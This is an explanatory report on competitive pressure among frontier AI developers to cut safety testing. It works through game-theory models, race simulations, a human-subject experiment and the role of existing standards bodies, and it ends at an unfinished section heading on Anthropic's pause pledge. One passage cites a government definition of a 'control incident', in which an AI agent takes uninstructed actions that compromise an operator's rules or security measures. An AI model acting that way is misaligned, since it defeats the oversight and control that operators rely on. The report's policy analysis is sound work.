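# AI development without a shared standards body: the coordination problem and ways out of it

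## What a standards body does, and why developers may cut safety without one

A frontier developer is a company that trains some of the most capable AI models of the day. The best-known American ones are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Each largely decides for itself how long to test a new model, which results would be bad enough to hold it back, and how much to tell anyone else. In many older industries, some of those decisions belong to a standards body, which is an organisation that writes shared requirements and sometimes also checks whether companies meet them or penalises those that don't. No single organisation does all of this for the world's frontier developers.

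Safety work takes money and, above all, time, and a company willing to do it may reconsider if a rival won't. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) argued that competition can turn safety into a collective action problem, in which every company would be better off if all kept up their safety work, but each expects to gain by cutting its own. All three listed OpenAI as their affiliation, so they were writing about their own industry. They define cooperating as keeping investment in safety at an acceptable level, and defecting as letting it fall below that. Companies that cooperate still compete on everything else.

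### Two developers, two choices

Suppose developers A and B are building similar models, and each must choose between full safety testing and rushing to release. The numbers below show how good each outcome is for each company overall, including revenue, reputation and any harm its model might do. A's payoff comes first.

| | B tests | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A rushes** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

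If both companies test their models, they reach the market at about the same time with sound products, and each gets a payoff of 3. If both rush, they still arrive together, but their models are riskier and each gets 2. If only one rushes, it takes most of the market and gets 4, while the other gets 1.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no player gains by changing only its own choice. If B tests, A gets 3 by testing and 4 by rushing. If B rushes, A gets 1 by testing and 2 by rushing. A therefore does better by rushing in either case. B's payoffs mirror A's, so B also does better by rushing, and the equilibrium is for both to rush.

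The only equilibrium is the bottom right-hand box, where both developers rush. A developer that switches to testing on its own drops from 2 to 1. In every other box, at least one developer gains by switching. Where both test, either can move from 3 to 4 by rushing, and where only one tests, that one can move from 1 to 2 by rushing too. The equilibrium therefore gives each developer 2, although each would get 3 if both tested. Games with this structure are called prisoner's dilemmas. Each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both prefer joint cooperation to joint defection.

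Neither developer in this example is reckless or badly informed. Both can see the better outcome and may sincerely want it. Promises don't produce that outcome, because even if A believes B's promise to test completely, A still does best by rushing.

The argument depends on the payoff of 4, and whether AI companies face a payoff like that is open to dispute. If being first is worth little, they have little to gain by rushing. Askell and colleagues gave reasons to think being first is valuable: the leader can lock in customers and get scarce hardware, data and talent before anyone else. But they also conceded that latecomers often do well, since they can learn from the leader's research and mistakes, and they presented their paper as an analysis of the more pessimistic scenarios.

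Drug companies care a lot about getting to market early, but they generally don't keep cutting safety to beat each other there. Askell and colleagues attribute this to regulation, liability and customer pressure, which in established industries make the company that caused a failure bear much of its cost. They expected all three to be weaker for AI. Customers can't easily judge how safe a model is, much of the harm may fall on people who never bought anything, and the damage from a catastrophe could exceed what any company can pay.

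### When trust is enough

Now lower the lone rusher's payoff from 4 to 2.5 and leave everything else alone. Perhaps large customers refuse an untested model when a tested one is on sale. (If both models are untested, customers have no such choice, which is why the 2s stay where they are.)

| | B tests | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests** | 3, 3 | 1, 2.5 |
| **A rushes** | 2.5, 1 | 2, 2 |

A's best choice now depends on B. If B tests, A gets 3 by testing and 2.5 by rushing, so A should test. If B rushes, A gets 1 by testing and 2 by rushing, so A should still rush. There are two equilibria, one where both test and one where both rush. This is an assurance game, also called a stag hunt, in which each player should cooperate if they are confident enough that the other will too.

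How sure is a matter of arithmetic. Let *p* be the probability, in A's estimation, that B will test. Askell and colleagues' condition for rational cooperation is that the expected payoff from testing exceeds the expected payoff from rushing:

3*p* + 1(1 − *p*) > 2.5*p* + 2(1 − *p*)

This simplifies to *p* > 2/3, so A should test if it is more than two-thirds confident that B will. In the original game, with 4 in place of 2.5, the condition is 1 + 2*p* > 2 + 2*p*, which is false for every value of *p*. Rushing is then worth exactly one point more than testing, however confident A is that B will test.

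The two-thirds threshold can also change. It would fall to one half if the developer that tests alone got 1.5 instead of 1, perhaps because a government reserved some contracts for tested models. It would also fall to one half if joint rushing were worth 1.5 instead of 2. Askell and colleagues sorted such changes into five factors that favour cooperation: more trust, a bigger gain from joint cooperation, a smaller loss for the company that cooperates alone, a smaller gain for the one that defects alone, and a worse result when everybody defects. They also warned that trust and distrust both reinforce themselves. A company that visibly loses confidence in a rival gives the rival a reason to lose confidence in return.

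Real developers release models repeatedly, so a company that rushes this year can expect its rivals to rush next year, which makes rushing now less attractive. Askell and colleagues noted that a repeated prisoner's dilemma may come to resemble a stag hunt for this reason. But retaliation requires that rivals notice the rushing and that enough rounds remain for retaliation to hurt. If progress were so fast that one lead could settle the contest, the developers' situation would again be close to the single-round game in the first table. Formal race models can vary features that a four-box table can't, such as the length of the race and the chance of disaster.

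### Four functions of a standards body

A standards body can define compliance, verify it, penalise breaches and decide who its members are, and each of these changes a different part of the strategic game between developers.

The tables are based on the assumption that everybody knows what "testing" means. In practice, one developer may spend two weeks on it and another two months, and both will say that they tested. Askell and colleagues pointed out that when an agreement is unclear, there may be no clear line between keeping it and breaking it, so companies cannot tell what to respond to. A company may even defect without meaning to. Defining compliance draws that line by establishing what counts as cooperating in the game. Until somebody does this, a standards body can do little with its other functions.

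American agencies did some of this in October 2026, when they published ten voluntary practices for incidents that arise while developers train or evaluate AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision). According to The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the document defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant action that nobody instructed and that compromises the operator's rules or security measures. An action that results from an attacker's planted text counts as instructed, so it falls outside the core of the definition. Without such a rule, two laboratories could observe the same event and only one of them record it as an incident. Definitions also become outdated quickly in AI. The White House, by contrast, finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 but had still not released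 it when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* appeared in September. Outsiders can hardly judge whether a developer has met requirements they haven't seen.

Verification changes what developers believe about each other. In the assurance game, if an inspector raises each developer's confidence that the other will test from one half to three quarters, both pass the threshold and will test without any fines. In the prisoner's dilemma, inspection alone achieves nothing, because A would rush even if it knew that B was testing. People who propose audits as the remedy for racing therefore assume, often without saying so, that the game is already an assurance game or that some penalty will follow a bad report.

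Companies can do some of the verification themselves by being open. Askell and colleagues suggested that companies explain their release decisions, let visitors into their laboratories and pay outsiders to find flaws. They did not recommend full openness, because some code is commercially sensitive and some systems are easy to misuse. An outside inspector partly solves this problem by examining the confidential material and publishing only a verdict. This works only if rivals believe the verdict, so the inspector needs to be independent.

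A standards body can change the payoffs by penalizing developers that rush. With a penalty of 1.5, the lone rusher's payoff in the first table falls from 4 to 2.5, as in the assurance game. But the penalty also applies when both developers rush, so their payoff falls from 2 to 0.5. Testing is now better whatever the rival does (3 against 2.5, and 1 against 0.5), so both test, and neither needs to trust the other. With these numbers, any certain penalty above 1 is enough. If the body catches only half of all breaches, the penalty has to be above 2 to have the same expected effect, so weaker inspection requires heavier penalties. These need not be fines. A developer might lose a certificate that its customers or insurers require, or its early access to new computing hardware, one of the incentives Askell and colleagues proposed.

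A standards body whose membership is incomplete can do harm, because its rules bind only members. Suppose the penalty of 1.5 applies to A, which has joined, but not to B, which hasn't. A will test whatever B does. B can work this out, so it rushes and collects 4. A gets 1, which is less than the 2 it would have had with no standards body, so it has good reason to leave if it is free to. An outsider (a developer that the standard does not bind) can therefore undo the arrangement for the members if it is a serious competitor. Another worry is that members will use the rules of admission against smaller rivals. Testing requirements that a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars can easily afford could keep a start-up out of the market, and large developers would have a commercial motive to write them that way.

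### Rules for products and rules for people

The standards discussed here are technical. They set requirements for a product or process, such as which tests a developer runs, what result is good enough, and which records it keeps. Professional standards instead govern the people who do the work, including who may be licensed, what duty they owe to the public as well as to their employer, and who can discipline them by taking away the licence.

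In the United States, a state board typically licenses structural engineers after a degree, examinations and several years of experience. State law reserves certain acts for licence-holders, such as sealing the plans for a public building, and an engineer who seals bad plans can lose the right to practise, even if someone else ordered it. Many engineers at American manufacturing companies are exempt, so licensing covers only part of the profession. People who train frontier models have no comparable licence, though they may have a doctorate, an employment contract and strong private views about safety. A computing society can publish a code of ethics and expel a member who breaks it, but expulsion doesn't stop that person from training models.

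Professional licensing makes it harder to overrule an employee who refuses to sign off. If a manager wants to release a model next week but the remaining tests need a month, an AI researcher's refusal is formally only an opinion. The manager can overrule it or give the task to a colleague, and knowing this gives the researcher a reason to keep quiet. A licensed engineer in the same position can answer that signing might end her career. The manager can't simply ask someone else, because the law requires a licensed engineer's signature and any other licensed engineer would take the same risk by signing. Engineers at competing firms would too, as long as the same rules cover them.

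Employees have a collective action problem of their own. If everyone refused to sign off on a release, it would have to wait, but an employee who refuses alone suffers for it and changes nothing. A professional duty enforced by discipline instead penalizes the person who signs off.

It is less clear that licensing would work for AI. A board can discipline an engineer for skipping a load calculation because engineers agree on how to do one. In 2019, Askell and colleagues described the ability to measure the expected harms of AI systems as extremely limited, and there is still no agreed test that shows a frontier model is safe. Until technical standards fill that gap, a licensing board would have little basis for disciplining anyone. Licensing also depends on a specific act for which one person is responsible. An engineer seals the drawings for a building, but a large staff works on a frontier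 model, and the decision to release it may be the only point at which one person could plausibly sign for its safety. Frontier researchers have some leverage without a licence because they are scarce and can threaten to resign, but this protects only those who are hard to replace.

### The bodies that already exist

Several organisations do part of a standards body's job, so saying that AI development has none is a simplification. Three of them matter most here.

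ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 is the artificial intelligence committee of the two main international standards organisations, ISO and IEC. It writes standards for AI in general, a much wider remit than frontier safety, and ISO lists dozens of other committees with which it exchanges documents, on subjects from railways to dentistry. Countries take part with one vote each, according to *AI Overview*, a set of slides by the committee's chair, Diab, so developers are not members. The standards are voluntary (iTeh Standards, *ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42/WG 1*), and a separate ISO committee covers conformity assessment, which means checking whether anyone follows a standard. SC 42 can therefore define compliance but not verify it or impose penalties, and it has no authority over the companies concerned.

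The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tests AI models. It was called the US AI Safety Institute until the reform announced in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, and since autumn 2026 it has been called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It has agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to examine their models before and after release, according to CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026). It can also test models that anyone can download, and NIST records an evaluation of one, the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro, in April 2026. The center also helped write the October incident practices, together with the National Security Agency and the federal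 cybersecurity agency, as ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* describes.

The center does verification and has begun to define standards, but it lacks penalties and binding membership. A presidential order of June 2026 provides for developers to voluntarily give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners. The order expressly rules out compulsory licensing or preclearance under this framework, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. A bill that two members of Congress introduced on 10 November would require developers to submit covered models to the National Security Agency before release, and release would generally depend on their carrying out the agency's recommendations. The center's neutrality as an inspector is also in some doubt. Its staff were recently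 asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), an Associated Press report that raised concerns about the center's independence.

The Frontier Model Forum is the developers' own association, a non-profit founded in 2023. The Forum's *Our mission* lists its work as identifying best practices, supporting standards development and safety research, and helping companies and governments share information. Member firms fund it, and their representatives make up its board. Applicants must show that they can build or deploy frontier models at scale and have a documented record on safety, according to the Forum's *Annual Report FY24 FY25* (2025). But its stated mandates don't include inspecting or penalising members, and a best practice does not define what counts as compliance. The Forum also doesn't cover developers that haven't joined. In 2025 its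 *Membership* page listed Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, but not xAI or any Chinese developer. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic now plan a separate standards authority, which they hope to launch by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

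## A modelled race: when skipping safety is the stable outcome

Whether frontier developers need a standards body that can punish, or only one that can inspect, depends on which game they are playing. The tables above assumed the payoffs that define each game. A race model instead calculates them from how much speed a developer gains by skipping safety work, how likely that makes a disaster, and what the winner gains. The same race can be a prisoner's dilemma at one level of risk and an assurance game at another.

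### Capability minus safety

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modelled a race between several teams to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works, so a team that wins at 0.7 has a 30 per cent chance of causing a disaster. The losers' precautions make no difference to that chance, because only the first AI counts.

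Every team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, no matter who causes it. A team values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. If *e* is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins as long as the AI works, and if *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, µ, which measures how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. A team can raise its score by at most 1 by dropping all its precautions. If µ is 10, that seldom changes who wins. If µ is close to 0, the teams are about equally able, the least careful one wins, and the only equilibrium is for no team to take any precautions.

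The equilibrium is easiest to derive when no team knows anybody's capability, including its own. (Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the real situation in 2013, when research groups knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build.) All *n* teams then choose the same safety level, *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. Suppose one of them shaves a tiny amount off its safety. Its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by µ, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to it. But it would have won 1/*n* of the time anyway, and in those cases it has only made a disaster more likely. The gain and the loss cancel out when *se*/µ = 1/*n*, which gives

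*s* = µ / (*en*)

or total safety if µ is at least as large as *en*.

They also solved two cases in which the teams know more. When each team knows only its own capability, weaker teams take bigger risks. When every team knows all the capabilities, the outcome depends on the gap between the best team and the runner-up. A leader that is far ahead can take full precautions, while one that is barely ahead has to cut its precautions until the runner-up no longer finds it worthwhile to undercut it. The table gives the chance of a disaster, calculated from their formulas with µ = 2.

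| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| **2 teams, enmity 1** | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| **5 teams, enmity 1** | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| **2 teams, enmity 0.5** | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| **5 teams, enmity 0.5** | 20% | 44% | 45% |

More teams and more enmity both make a disaster more likely in this model, so Armstrong and colleagues proposed merging teams, sharing discoveries, building trust, and making agreements that move everybody away from the equilibrium. The one exception is that extra teams reduce the danger when teams know only their own capabilities and skill matters a lot. With µ = 5 and an enmity of 0.5, the chance of a disaster is 3 per cent with two teams and 1.3 per cent with five. Only weak teams take risks in this case, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams.

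The surprising effect of knowledge in this model concerns knowledge of capability, whereas a safety inspector reports on precautions, so it counts less against inspection than it seems to. A standards body could in principle publish its findings on precautions and keep those on capability confidential, although testing the safety of a frontier model usually involves finding out what it can do. Armstrong and colleagues conceded that secrecy gets in the way of the trust that agreements need. Under their formulas, full public knowledge is also safer than private knowledge when enmity is low and skill matters little.

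### Rounds, speed and imitation

That race is over in a single move. In *To regulate or not*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) spread it over many rounds and dropped the assumption that developers calculate their best move. They used evolutionary game theory, which studies which behaviour takes over a population in the long run. Here the population is 100 virtual developers, who meet in pairs and tend to copy whoever has earned more.

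In each round, two developers share a small amount of revenue in proportion to their speed. A safe developer pays a cost and moves at speed 1. An unsafe one pays nothing and moves at a higher speed, *s*, set to 1.5 in most of the examples. The first to finish takes a large prize, and they split it if they finish together. A developer that skips safety in every round loses everything with probability *p*, and one that skips it half the time runs half that risk. The loss falls only on the developer that took the risk, so a careful rival keeps what it has.

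When the finish is near and the prize is much larger than the revenue, two safe developers each get half the prize. Two unsafe developers also get half each and finish *s* times as fast, so they earn *s* times as much per round, but they keep it only with probability 1 − *p*. A population of safe developers therefore earns more than a population of unsafe ones if *p* is greater than 1 − 1/*s*.

Suppose a developer is equally likely to meet a safe or an unsafe rival. If it is safe, it gets half the prize against a safe rival and nothing against an unsafe one. If it is unsafe, it gets the whole prize against a safe rival and half against an unsafe one, which is three times as much on average, and it earns this *s* times as fast. The safe strategy does better, and spreads by imitation, only if *p* is greater than 1 − 1/(3*s*).

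With a speed of 1.5, the two thresholds are 0.33 and 0.78. Above 0.78, safe development is better for the population and takes over without help. Below 0.33, unsafe development earns more and takes over. In between, developers would all earn more if they were all safe, but the population still drifts to unsafe development. Han and colleagues call this range the dilemma zone and argue that it is the only one where a short race needs regulation. With five competitors instead of two, its upper limit rises from 0.78 to 0.94, because a larger group is more likely to include someone who skips safety and wins.

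Two of their findings are discouraging for mild remedies. First, they added a conditional strategy, which starts safe and then copies the rival's last move. Such reciprocity sustains cooperation in many repeated games, and Askell and colleagues had hoped for something similar in AI. It changes nothing in the short race, because the unsafe developer gains its lead before anybody can retaliate and the prize goes to whoever is in front. Second, they gave each unsafe round a chance of exposure, in which case the developer loses that round's revenue. The two thresholds stay the same however high that chance is, because a round's revenue is trivial next to the prize. A standards body that could only cause an offender a brief loss of revenue would therefore have little effect on a race like this.

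In a very long race the problem is reversed, and safety can take over even where developers would earn more without it. This is because revenue along the way matters more than the prize, and retaliation has time to work. On Han and colleagues' usual figures and with no exposure, conditional safety beats unsafe development once *p* passes 0.25, although developers as a whole earn more from unsafe development until *p* reaches 0.5. They conclude that policy in that range should encourage risk-taking. Applying the model therefore requires knowing how close the finish is, and people in the industry disagree about that by decades.

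### An experiment with human players

These results come from equations and simulated populations. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) have since tested the idea on people. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, they paired participants online and told them that each represented a company in a race for technological supremacy. The paper dates from July 2026, but they collected the data between June 2024 and July 2025.

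In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moved a player forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5. If both chose Safe, they earned 1 point each for the round, and if both chose Unsafe, they earned 2 each. If they chose differently, the unsafe player got 2.4 and the safe one 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each further round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last, so the average length was nine. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players got 50 each.

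Choosing Unsafe carried a risk of a setback that wiped out all of a player's earnings from the race. Only winners and tied players faced this risk. It was calculated by multiplying a maximum risk by the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe. The three treatments differed only in the maximum, which was 10, 60 or 90 per cent. Players could see each other's previous choice, earnings, risk and position.

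Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and 340 finished. Most of the others ran out of time or failed a comprehension test. The main analysis covers 2,888 decisions that 338 people in 172 pairs made from the second round onward.

Participants chose Unsafe in 56 per cent of rounds at maximum risks of both 60 and 90 per cent, although the researchers had registered a prediction, before collecting data, that people would choose Safe more often at 90. Participants' taste for risk, measured by a choice between six gambles, didn't predict how often they chose Unsafe. The researchers later added a treatment with a maximum risk of 10 per cent, in which participants chose Unsafe more often, in 64 per cent of rounds. The difference from each of the other treatments only just passes the usual test of statistical significance. (One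 figure caption in the paper reverses the direction, but the summary statistics are clear.) The treatments also ran on different dates with different people. South Africans made up about two-thirds of the 10 per cent group and under a quarter of the 60 per cent group, so the risk level may not be the only reason for the gap.

After their main predictions failed, they looked for other patterns. The strongest was that players tended to copy their rivals. In a model that also included a player's own last move and position, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high after the rival had chosen Unsafe as after the rival had chosen Safe. Players who opened with Unsafe were also somewhat more likely to choose it later.

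The evidence for the paper's title is much weaker. In the full model, players who were behind chose Unsafe more often when both sides had played Safe in the previous round. That result has a *p*-value of 0.048 if the model includes each player's opening move and 0.113 if it doesn't. After a player's own Unsafe move against a safe rival, the estimated effect has the opposite sign, and in the simpler model players who were ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to choose Unsafe. "Following your rival drives unsafe development" would have been better supported as a title, but that result also depends on the type of regression. In the preregistered type, which gives each pair its own baseline, the estimate for the rival's move shrinks by more than half and narrowly misses significance.

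Fernández Domingos and Han call the findings exploratory and warn that they can't isolate one round's choice as the cause of the next, since both depend on everything that came before. They also point out that every participant had a rival, so the data can't show whether competition made people less careful. And a 20-minute game for a few pounds, with no board, customers or regulator, is very different from a decision to release a frontier model. The experiment makes it only a little more plausible that one developer's corner-cutting spreads to the next.

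### Which game the race is

The experiment's payoffs show how the game changes with the risk. Suppose two developers each stick to one strategy for nine rounds, and *p* is the chance that an always-unsafe developer's work ends in disaster. If both are safe, each earns 9 points over the rounds and 50 from the split prize. A safe developer with an unsafe rival earns 0.6 per round and no prize, while its rival earns 2.4 per round plus the full prize of 100, if it escapes disaster. Two unsafe developers each earn 2 per round plus 50, on the same condition. The table gives the row player's total.

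| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Safe** | 59 | 5.4 |
| **Unsafe** | (1 − *p*) × 121.6 | (1 − *p*) × 68 |

Both-safe is stable when a lone unsafe developer would get no more than 59, which is true from *p* = 0.515 upwards. Both-unsafe is stable when (1 − *p*) × 68 is at least 5.4, which is true up to *p* = 0.921. The two developers prefer both-safe to both-unsafe only when *p* is above 0.132. Fernández Domingos and Han derive all three thresholds, which divide the race as follows.

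| Chance of disaster | Stable outcomes | Type of game |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.132 | Both unsafe, and both prefer it | No dilemma between the developers |
| 0.132 to 0.515 | Both unsafe, though both prefer safety | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 0.515 to 0.921 | Both safe, or both unsafe | Assurance game |
| Above 0.921 | Both safe | No dilemma |

So people who deny that the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma may well be right, but the implications depend on the level of risk. If the risk is very low, developers have no common interest in slowing down, and any case for a standards body has to rest on other people's interests. If the risk is high, trust between developers can be enough to make safety the better choice for each of them. At *p* = 0.6, a developer should choose safety if it is at least 68 per cent confident that its rival will too, and at *p* = 0.9 it needs to be only 3 per cent confident.

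None of the experiment's three treatments falls in the prisoner's dilemma range of this table. At 10 per cent the players did better if both were unsafe, and at 60 and 90 per cent both-safe was stable. The design still makes sense for studying the dilemma because real players aren't limited to two fixed strategies. Fernández Domingos and Han also analysed a version that adds two conditional strategies, which open with either Safe or Unsafe and then copy the rival. In that version, always playing Safe is not an equilibrium at any of the three risk levels, because a player who opens with Unsafe and is safe from then on finishes half a step ahead of an always-safe rival and takes the whole prize at almost no risk. At 10 and 60 per cent, the stable outcomes all involve constant Unsafe play. At 90 per cent, the stable strategy is to open with Safe and copy the rival. This is partly an artefact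 of the game, in which the loser can't suffer a setback, so a player can gain by staying just behind a reckless opponent.

The developers also have to agree on *p*, and there is no reason to think they do. Suppose A believes the risk is 0.1 and B believes it is 0.6. A expects to do better by being unsafe whatever B does. B would prefer to be safe if A were safe, but it can see that A will be unsafe, and against an unsafe rival it expects 27.2 from being unsafe and 5.4 from being safe. So both end up unsafe, even though only A thinks the risk is low. A standards body could therefore change the outcome even without penalties, by providing shared methods for measuring the risk.

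### How large a penalty would have to be

The paper doesn't cover penalties, so the calculations below are this report's own, based on the paper's payoffs. At *p* = 0.3, which is inside the prisoner's dilemma range, an unsafe developer expects a payoff of 85.1 against a safe rival and 47.6 against an unsafe one.

A developer with a safe rival gains 85.1 − 59 = 26.1 by being unsafe, so an expected penalty above 26.1 makes both-safe stable. But a developer with an unsafe rival gains 47.6 − 5.4 = 42.2 by being unsafe too. When the expected penalty is between 26.1 and 42.2, both-safe and both-unsafe are therefore both stable, and the developers are in an assurance game. With an expected penalty of 30, for instance, each developer would have to be about 76 per cent confident that the other will be safe to do better by being safe itself. Above 42.2, safety is the best choice whatever the rival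 does.

If the standards body catches only half of all breaches, the fines themselves have to be about 52.2 and 84.4. Two unsafe developers earn at most 68 each from the race, so the larger fine would exceed all they made. A diversified company could pay it out of its other business, but a start-up with a single product could not. After a disaster, there may be nothing left to collect. If the body can fine only the 70 per cent of offenders that avoid a disaster, the larger fine has to rise to about 121.

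A single lapse is harder to deter than being unsafe in every round. In a nine-round race against an always-safe rival, a developer that is unsafe once earns 110.4 with a risk of only one-thirtieth, for an expected total of 106.7. That is 47.7 more than it would get by being safe throughout, so deterring the lapse would take an expected penalty of more than 47.7, compared with 26.1 for nine unsafe rounds. A fine proportional to the number of unsafe rounds would therefore be close to useless here. One lapse is also presumably easier to hide than nine.

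All this assumes that developers respond to expected losses, which the experiment gives some reason to doubt. Raising the maximum risk of losing everything from 60 to 90 per cent made no visible difference to how often people chose Unsafe. A fine announced in advance may be easier to reason about than a growing chance of a setback, and companies employ people to do that reasoning. But the result gives no reason to expect that a modest increase in penalties would have a predictable effect.

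### What second place is worth

The winner of this game gets all 100 points, even if it wins by only half a step. A sceptic could accept the arithmetic but object that the AI market doesn't work this way, since several companies sell similar models and a customer who likes the second-best one can buy it.

How the prize is split matters a great deal. Suppose the winner gets 60 of the 100 points and the runner-up gets 40, with everything else unchanged. A safe developer with an unsafe rival now earns 45.4 instead of 5.4, while the unsafe one expects (1 − *p*) × 81.6. Safety by both developers becomes stable from about *p* = 0.28 instead of 0.515, and above about 0.33 safety is best whatever the rival does. These figures are again the author's calculations. At the 30 per cent risk used above, the developers would already be in an assurance game without any penalty. Changing the size of the prize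 has far less effect, because a larger prize also raises what two safe developers share.

Much of the disagreement about AI races is about this number. Policy can change it, for example by splitting a large public contract between two suppliers.

### Harm to rivals and to everybody else

In the experiment and in the basic version of Han's model, an unsafe developer risks only its own earnings. A disaster from a frontier model might also ruin the developer's competitors, by destroying public confidence or causing physical damage. One might expect this wider risk to make companies more careful.

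In these models, the prospect of a disaster that also harms rivals doesn't discourage unsafe development, because a company that weighs only its own payoff ignores its rival's losses. Han and colleagues ran a version in which a disaster also wipes out some or all of the safe rival's earnings. In the short race, both thresholds stayed the same, since a safe developer that has lost to an unsafe one has almost no earnings left to lose. In the long race, unsafe development became more common, because being careful is less attractive if somebody else's carelessness can ruin you anyway.

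The 2026 payoffs give much the same result. If either developer's disaster wipes out both, and the two risks are independent, both-safe is still stable at risks of 0.515 and above, and both-unsafe at risks up to 0.921. But two unsafe developers now keep their 68 only if neither has a disaster, so both-safe is better for them from a risk of about 0.07 instead of 0.132, and the prisoner's dilemma covers a wider range of risks. Armstrong and colleagues assumed that a disaster is equally bad for every team, and the teams in their model still cut safety.

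These payoffs leave out harm to the public. Including it doesn't change the equilibria, but it can change which outcome is best. At *p* = 0.1, two unsafe developers expect a combined 122.4 points and two safe ones get 118, so the companies do better when both are unsafe. But two unsafe developers also expect 0.2 disasters between them. If each disaster does more than 22 points of harm to outsiders, less than a quarter of the prize, society as a whole is better off with two safe developers. The companies would not choose that outcome, either individually or by agreement, so a standards body they run for their mutual benefit would have no reason to demand safety here. This is one argument for giving people outside the industry a say in its rules.

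### Companies that calculate

When a company's directors choose a safety policy, they try to predict what rivals will do rather than copy a random competitor that looks richer. If the dilemma zone existed only because of imitation, we could learn little from it about how directors choose.

Most of this result doesn't depend on imitation. In the short race with a speed of 1.5, a calculating developer with a safe rival prefers to be unsafe whenever *p* is below about 0.67, because it would get the whole prize instead of half and get it sooner. Calculating developers are therefore in an ordinary prisoner's dilemma when *p* is between 0.33 and 0.67, and they end up unsafe, as imitators do. Between 0.67 and 0.78, imitators still drift towards unsafe development, but calculating developers are in an assurance game and could agree to be safe if they trusted each other. Above 0.78, imitators become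 safe, but calculating developers that distrust each other can still get stuck in unsafe development, since being safe against an unsafe rival earns almost nothing in this race.

The human players in the experiment were not especially strategic either. At a maximum risk of 90 per cent, the only equilibrium of the four-strategy game involves no unsafe play, but the players chose Unsafe more than half the time. Fernández Domingos and Han got their simulated population to match the data only by adding a lot of random behaviour. Professional managers would probably do better, though businesses also sometimes follow a rival's last move.

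The size of the population is a more serious weakness of the evolutionary models. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020) placed at least 100 developers on networks, so that each competed only with its neighbours. When all had about the same number of neighbours, the results hardly changed. When a few had very many and most had few, unsafe development became much rarer in nearly all conditions. They conclude that regulators could concentrate on an influential minority and let the others follow. That may be good advice for the thousands of companies that build products on AI, but at the frontier nearly every developer belongs to the influential minority, so there is no larger group to follow its lead.

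### Penalties that suppress useful work

Skipping a precaution is sometimes reasonable, because some precautions aren't worth taking and a rule that enforces them delays products that would benefit people. In *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020) tried to determine when skipping precautions becomes a problem.

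Han and colleagues let safe developers punish unsafe rivals by slowing them down, though this also slows the punisher. In practice, this could mean reporting misconduct to the authorities or refusing to collaborate. Punishment works in the dilemma zone, and can work even when the punisher loses as much speed as the offender. If it stops both completely, nobody wins the prize by cheating, and the punishing strategy has the advantage over unsafe development throughout the zone. Below 0.33, unsafe development is more profitable for everyone in the model. Punishment that slows offenders a lot and punishers only a little reduces unsafe development there too, leaving developers poorer. The researchers call this over-regulation.

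Rewards don't have this side effect. In another version of the model, safe developers help each other go faster, for instance by sharing knowledge or staff, which doesn't suppress fast development where the risk is low. In the dilemma zone, rewards can help, but only if the recipient gains more speed than the giver loses, and punishment is usually more effective. Rewarding also remains rare, because a safe developer that accepts help but never gives it always does better. Han and colleagues therefore recommend rewards when nobody knows how risky a technology is, and strong sanctions when it is clearly dangerous, as with new aircraft or medical products.

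Their warning deserves to be taken seriously, but it rests on a narrow idea of what is useful, since welfare in these models is the developers' average payoff. Counting the public's losses from the previous calculation shows that some of the fast work a sanction suppresses was profitable only because other people carried the risk. The real boundary depends on *p*, which nobody can yet measure for a frontier model. The case for gentle rules at low risk is sound, but developers have obvious reasons to claim that their own risk is low.

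Sanctions can also work without advance knowledge of the risk. *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (Han, 2022) compares sanctions on every unsafe developer with sanctions only on those that voluntarily committed to safety and then broke their word. The second arrangement also greatly reduces unsafe development in the dilemma zone, and it avoids over-regulation at low risk because developers can decline to commit. Developers of dangerous systems can decline too, and so stay outside the arrangement. In more general work on commitments, Han's group found that those proposing a deal can keep out insincere signatories by requiring enough compensation from anyone who breaks it.

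## Company safety policies: Anthropic's pause pledge and its withdrawal

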